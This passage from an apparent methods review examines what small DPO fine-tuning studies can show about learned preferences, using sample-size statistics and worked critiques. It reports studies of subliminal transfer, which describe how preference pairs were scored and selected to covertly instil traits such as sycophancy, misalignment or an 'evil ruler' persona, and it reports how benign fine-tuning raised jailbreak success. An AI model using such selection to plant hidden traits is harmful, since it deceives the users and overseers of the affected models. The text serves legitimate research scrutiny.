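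| The same, but the base model already favoured housing blocks | DPO reversed the SFT model's lean and restored an older one |
| Normal, swapped and shuffled labels all strengthen the starting lean | DPO amplified the model's default for reasons other than the labels |
| Prompting or best-of-n sampling matches DPO | The answers were within reach beforehand, but the direction of the lean remains open |
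| Steering with the base model's direction fails | Undecided, since one direction may not capture the preference |
| The password-locked model and its twin respond alike | Undecided for latent preferences, which the test can't detect |
| No topic moves under any labels | Undecided, since training may have been too light or the measurements too coarse |

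## What small studies can and cannot show

The experiment with the invented teas needs at least nine DPO runs and thousands of test answers. That is affordable on a model with half a billion parameters but expensive on one a hundred times larger, so small studies supply much of the evidence about DPO. How much to trust a small study depends on which part of it is small.

| What is small | What becomes uncertain |
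|---|---|
| The model | Whether a larger model would respond in the same way |
| The number of preference pairs | Whether a weak signal in the labels would show up with more data |
| The number of training steps | Whether a null result would survive longer training |
| The number of test prompts | How the model behaves on other prompts, and how rare a behaviour was before DPO |
| The number of training runs | Whether the data or chance caused a change |
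| The share of weights trained, as with LoRA adapters | Whether full training would change the model differently |

A study can have a large training set and a small test set, or the reverse. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, trained models on about 70,000 preference pairs for each animal preference but tested them with ten prompts. An exploratory experiment on raters' national opinions used about 600 training pairs per country but roughly 1,000 test questions for some countries.

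### Proving that something can happen

One clear case proves that something is possible and refutes any claim that it never happens. Aden-Ali and colleagues refuted the claim that preference pairs can teach only what a reader can find in them. They instructed a teacher model to love a certain animal and measured how the instruction changed its lean on each pair in a public dataset:

w = (lean towards the chosen answer with the instruction) − (lean without it).

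The researchers removed pairs that mentioned the animal, shortened the answers to 32 tokens, scored each pair by dividing its w by its length, and kept the pairs with the top 5% of positive scores. DPO on those pairs made the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 bring up the animal in answers on unrelated subjects. In an answer about household budgets, the model trained on the pairs chosen for elephants compared unexpected bills to elephants lurking in the bushes.

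*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports a similar result for sycophancy and misalignment, using 25,000 pairs selected from 740,000. In every student model, the targeted trait became stronger than in both the starting model and a version trained on random pairs. Neither study shows how often ordinary preference data have such effects, because both used pairs chosen to produce them.

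Small studies can also repeat training many times. Roe and colleagues needed hundreds of runs to find that amplification depended on one particular initial model. *measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* uses the PolyPythias, small base models available with different random seeds, and one of its goals is to avoid reporting only the cases that work. If training had no systematic effect, three runs would still all shift a lean in the same direction a quarter of the time, and six runs about 3% of the time.

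### How many answers a test needs

Suppose a behaviour never appears in n independent answers. The highest rate that would still give this result 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

If the behaviour appears in none of 60 answers, its true rate could still be nearly 5%, and after 1,000 such answers it could still be about 0.3%. Ruling out the one-in-10,000 rate from the street-closure example takes about 30,000 answers without the behaviour.

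*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) shows how this limits a comparison with a base model. It counted words in Qwen3 1.7B's answers to introspective questions before and after post-training. "Experience" rose from 15% to 35%, which fits amplification. "Philosophy" rose to 34% from an unknown rate below 9%, where the study couldn't distinguish a real rate from noise. The word's log-odds rose by 1.8 if the base model's rate was 8%, but by 8.5 if it was one in 10,000.

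Detecting a change takes many answers too. To detect a change from rate p₁ to rate p₂ four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a tester needs roughly

n = 15.7 · p̄(1 − p̄) / (p₂ − p₁)²

independent answers from each model, where p̄ is the average of the two rates. Software such as *evalci* (2026) does this calculation automatically. In every row of the table below, the odds rise by half, a shift of 0.41 in log-odds.

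| Rate before | Rate after | Independent answers needed from each model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 390 |
| 20% | 27.3% | 540 |
| 5% | 7.3% | 1,700 |
| 1% | 1.5% | 8,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 79,000 |

A small study can measure a shift in a common behaviour far better than the same shift in a rare one, but disputes about whether DPO created a preference mostly concern behaviours that were rare before fine-tuning.

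Studies that use automated judges need larger samples because the judges make mistakes. If a judge mislabels 10% of answers in each direction, a true change from 50% to 60% looks like a change from 50% to 58%, and detecting it takes about 610 answers per model. The problem is worse for rare behaviours. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of answers will report about ten cases in 1,000 even if the behaviour never occurs.

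Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two models question by question, which cancels out the variation that comes from some questions being hard for both. When the answer is a single token, he also recommends using that token's probability instead of sampling. In one of his examples, each model answers 198 questions once, and the smallest difference the test can reliably detect is 13.2 percentage points. Ten answers per question lower that to 7.5 points. By the same formula, even unlimited answers would lower it only to 6.6, so detecting a smaller difference requires more questions.

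### Many answers to few prompts

These calculations assume independent answers, and repeated answers to one prompt aren't independent. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, gives the standard correction, known as the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1),

where m is the number of answers per prompt and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. Dividing the total number of answers by the design effect gives the number of independent answers they are worth. With 10 prompts, 100 answers to each and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 30.7, so the 1,000 answers are worth about 33. Miller found that on one reading test with several questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

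Aden-Ali and colleagues describe the animal mentions as "essentially nonexistent" before DPO, based on 100 answers to each of ten prompts. That is good evidence about those ten prompts, but if a quarter of all neutral prompts produced the behaviour, a random set of ten would include none of them about 6% of the time. The 12 prompts per trait that Roe and colleagues used leave nearly as much uncertainty. Because a latent preference appears only under certain conditions, small studies give the least support to the claim that a preference was absent before training.

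Testing a trained model on only a few prompts can also be misleading. Aden-Ali and colleagues also selected preference pairs to give three models the persona of an evil ruler. When they asked how the models would handle challenges to their authority, all three gave evil answers about as often as, or more often than, models instructed to be evil. When they asked whether the models would build a hospital rather than a weapons factory, only one of the three was significantly more evil than the controls.

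Magistrali and colleagues used 50 test questions, but all of them asked for a favourite animal in different words. Their error estimates therefore reflect how the result might change with other wordings, but provide little evidence about other situations where a liking for cats might matter.

### Opinions from neutral conversations

The experiment on national opinions followed a 2025 Anthropic result in which models picked up a preference for an animal from number sequences written by another model. It tested whether preference labels could pass on raters' political views in the same way. The researchers took non-political conversations from PRISM, the source of Bhatia and colleagues' test questions, and grouped the preference pairs by whether the rater came from the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile or Mexico. They then trained one copy of Qwen2.5 0.5B per country with DPO, using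 adapters and about 110 updates.

One study found no reliable transfer of opinions. It scored how closely each model's answers to international survey questions matched the answers from each of four countries, with 1 meaning identical distributions. A model's own-country advantage was its score for its own country minus its average score for the other three. The advantage was +0.022 for the American model, +0.021 for the British, −0.016 for the Mexican and −0.033 for the Chilean, and every confidence interval included zero.

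Transfer would have been hard to detect with this measure even if it had occurred. All four models were closer to American and British opinion (about 0.74) than to Chilean and Mexican opinion (0.70 to 0.72). Without any training, a model that scored 0.74 for the first two countries and 0.71 for the others would have an advantage of +0.02 if labelled American and −0.02 if labelled Chilean. Comparing each score with the model's score before DPO would avoid this problem.

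In the one comparison that reached significance, the British model matched Chilean opinion better than the Chilean model did, by 0.0024 (p < 0.001). The test shows that these two models differ, but it can't show that their raters' nationality is the reason, because two models trained on different sets of preference pairs from Chilean raters might differ just as much.

The researchers' three online posts about the study all report a subtle difference in writing style between the American and British models, but even that is doubtful. Three of 22 style features passed their test, and about one would pass by chance. With 150 American and 140 British answers, a standardised difference has to exceed about 0.23 to be distinguishable from noise. The difference in colon use (0.27) is large enough, but the differences in question marks (0.21) and variety of vocabulary (0.17) are not.

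A classifier using all 22 features predicted a model's nationality correctly 52.7% of the time, with a standard error of about 2.9 points. Always guessing "American" would have scored 51.7%. One of the three posts correctly describes the result as "just a hair above random guessing", while the other two call it statistically significant.

The null result doesn't conflict with the findings of Aden-Ali and colleagues, who used more than 100 times as many pairs and selected them for their effect. The small study's researchers suggest that 600 pairs may have been too few and that the model's existing opinions may have been too strong. The data don't yet support either explanation. The null result would be more useful with a positive control, such as a run with openly political pairs, to show that the test can detect a transfer of opinion in the same model.

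### Three styles in a student project

In their Stanford course project, *Stylized user preference alignment with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, Breuch and Cardoso Ferreira (2025) trained Qwen2.5 0.5B to write in authoritative, persuasive and sycophantic styles. After SFT, they had a larger model answer the UltraFeedback prompts in these styles. They used the stylised answer as the chosen one in every pair and kept the original rejected answer. They stopped training after 100 steps because the outputs degenerated.

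The sycophantic model praised users so heavily that it often neglected their questions, including one about a Python function. This is convincing evidence that a short DPO run can produce such a style. The run was strong despite being short, because at its beta of 0.0075 a pair reaches the reported loss of 0.10 only after its lean has moved by about 300, compared with about 22 at a beta of 0.1.

The project's measurements support less than its summary suggests. The summary reports that accuracy fell from 0.78 after SFT to 0.30 in the authoritative model, but these figures are the average share of the other models that each model outscored. The average score on the five underlying tests fell only from 51.4% to 48.8%, which was enough to lower the model's rank by several places because the models scored similarly.

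Win rates against the original model came from 50 examples. The authoritative model won 54% and the persuasive one 40%, a difference of 1.4 standard errors, and a second automated judge ranked the persuasive model higher. The gap between the sycophantic model's 26% and the SFT model's 82% is too large to be noise.

Breuch and Cardoso Ferreira also noticed that the model already ranked many of the authoritative pairs correctly at the start of training, and they suggest that this style was closer to its earlier training. That would be a useful sign of an existing preference. But the model learned the sycophantic style fastest, and the answers probably differed in length as well as tone. Counting how often the SFT model praised users or sounded authoritative would have measured its existing preferences more directly.

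### Results that change with longer training

In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) show what a short experiment can miss. They compared DPO, SFT and four other methods by training five instruction-tuned models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, on harmless material such as school mathematics. They then tested how often five known tricks got the models to comply with harmful requests.

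After 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, the choice of method made little difference. By 200,000 to 400,000 tokens, the methods' results had diverged, and the tricks worked increasingly well on models trained with SFT or DPO. Agreement with manipulative, narcissistic and psychopathic statements became clearly more common only at 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, and only under DPO and SFT, not under ORPO or a method with a KL penalty. Someone who had stopped at 50,000 tokens would have concluded that the choice of method doesn't matter for safety.

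The results are less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. Across all training lengths, the tricks' average success rate against Llama 3.1 8B was 8.5% after SFT on mathematics, 9.1% after DPO and 11.5% with the KL penalty, which was supposed to protect the model. On legal questions, all six methods scored between 11.8% and 12.3%. These averages include the short runs, so the methods could still diverge in the long ones. The DPO formula in the paper also leaves out the reference model. If the code does too, the results are for a method without DPO's usual constraint to stay close to the starting model.

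Vennemeyer and colleagues warn that the sizes of these effects may not carry over to frontier models or to training without adapters. Even their longest runs were short compared with those used for released models. Olmo 3, for example, was trained on about 260,000 preference pairs, which would total 26 million tokens even at only 100 tokens per pair.

### Base models that have seen chatbot text

Small studies often use a public base model to represent what pretraining on human writing produces. This is risky for recent models, because their training data may include other models' outputs. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that nobody can rule this out for base models such as Llama and Mistral, and treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as relatively clean.

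*Base LLMs refuse too* reports that base models refused 48% of harmful requests and chat models refused 90%, while both refused 3% of harmless ones. In two of the models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, chat training reinforced a mechanism that the base model already had. LLaMA 1 7B, whose training data predate ChatGPT, showed a contrasting pattern. A commenter on *Base LLMs refuse too* points out that the pretraining data for Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, included instruction data and text generated by Qwen 1.5. So a base model's tendency to refuse may come from an earlier chatbot's post-training.

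Finding chatbot text in the pretraining data doesn't prove that it affected the model. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), a study of how models describe themselves, compared base models from the Pythia and OLMo families, whose developers assembled their data at different times. It counted relevant phrases in the data and tested a one-billion-parameter OLMo at 32 points in pretraining. The behaviour that the data was expected to instil stayed flat over four trillion tokens.

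A study that compares a DPO-trained model with its base model can show that a preference existed before post-training. To trace that preference to human writing, researchers would need an older model or a searchable record of the pretraining data. They also have to prompt the base model in a suitable format. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* reports that Qwen3 1.7B's base model produced gibberish when given prompts in chat format, which a tester could mistake for the absence of a preference.

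### Other traits, models and sizes

A study of one trait can give an unrepresentative answer. Magistrali and colleagues got clear DPO results for lions but not for pandas. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found a sharper contrast after fine-tuning on news summaries written by a model with a favourite animal. A preference for whales passed to the new model almost 100% of the time, while a preference for giraffes never did.

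Results also vary between similar models. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* tested whether a bias toward a particular answer letter passes from one model to another. The bias transferred in seven of eight models, but the shift ranged from less than 0.2 percentage points to about 10.

Only some results from small models hold for larger ones. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) measured how firmly models hold to an answer under pressure and how much they discount a source that the prompt has flagged. Post-training made models firmer at every size tested, so a small model would have shown the same direction of effect. But the discount was only 0.2 in log-odds (a factor of about 1.2 in the odds) for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 Instruct, compared with 3.6 to 4.3 (a factor of about 37 to 74) for the versions with 14 to 72 billion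 parameters.

None of the base models showed a clear discount. An experimenter with only the 7-billion-parameter pair would have found almost nothing before or after post-training and might have stopped there, even though the larger pairs contain a good candidate for a preference that post-training created. Testing two or three sizes from one family is an easy precaution, but it wouldn't always be enough, because the discount didn't grow steadily with size.

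### Claims that fit the evidence

The left column gives examples of claims a well-run small study could support, and the right column gives the broader claims readers might wrongly infer from them.

| A small study may claim | It may not claim |
|---|---|
| The behaviour occurred in under 0.3% of answers to these prompts before DPO | The model had no such tendency before DPO |
| DPO on these pairs reversed this model's lean | DPO usually reverses leans |
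| Swapping the labels reversed the change, so the labels set its direction | Earlier training played no part |
| Any effect was probably smaller than 10 percentage points | DPO had no effect |
| The base model already leaned this way | The lean came from human writing |
| The lean moved by 1.4 in a model with half a billion parameters after 600 pairs | It would move as far in a larger model or a full training pipeline |
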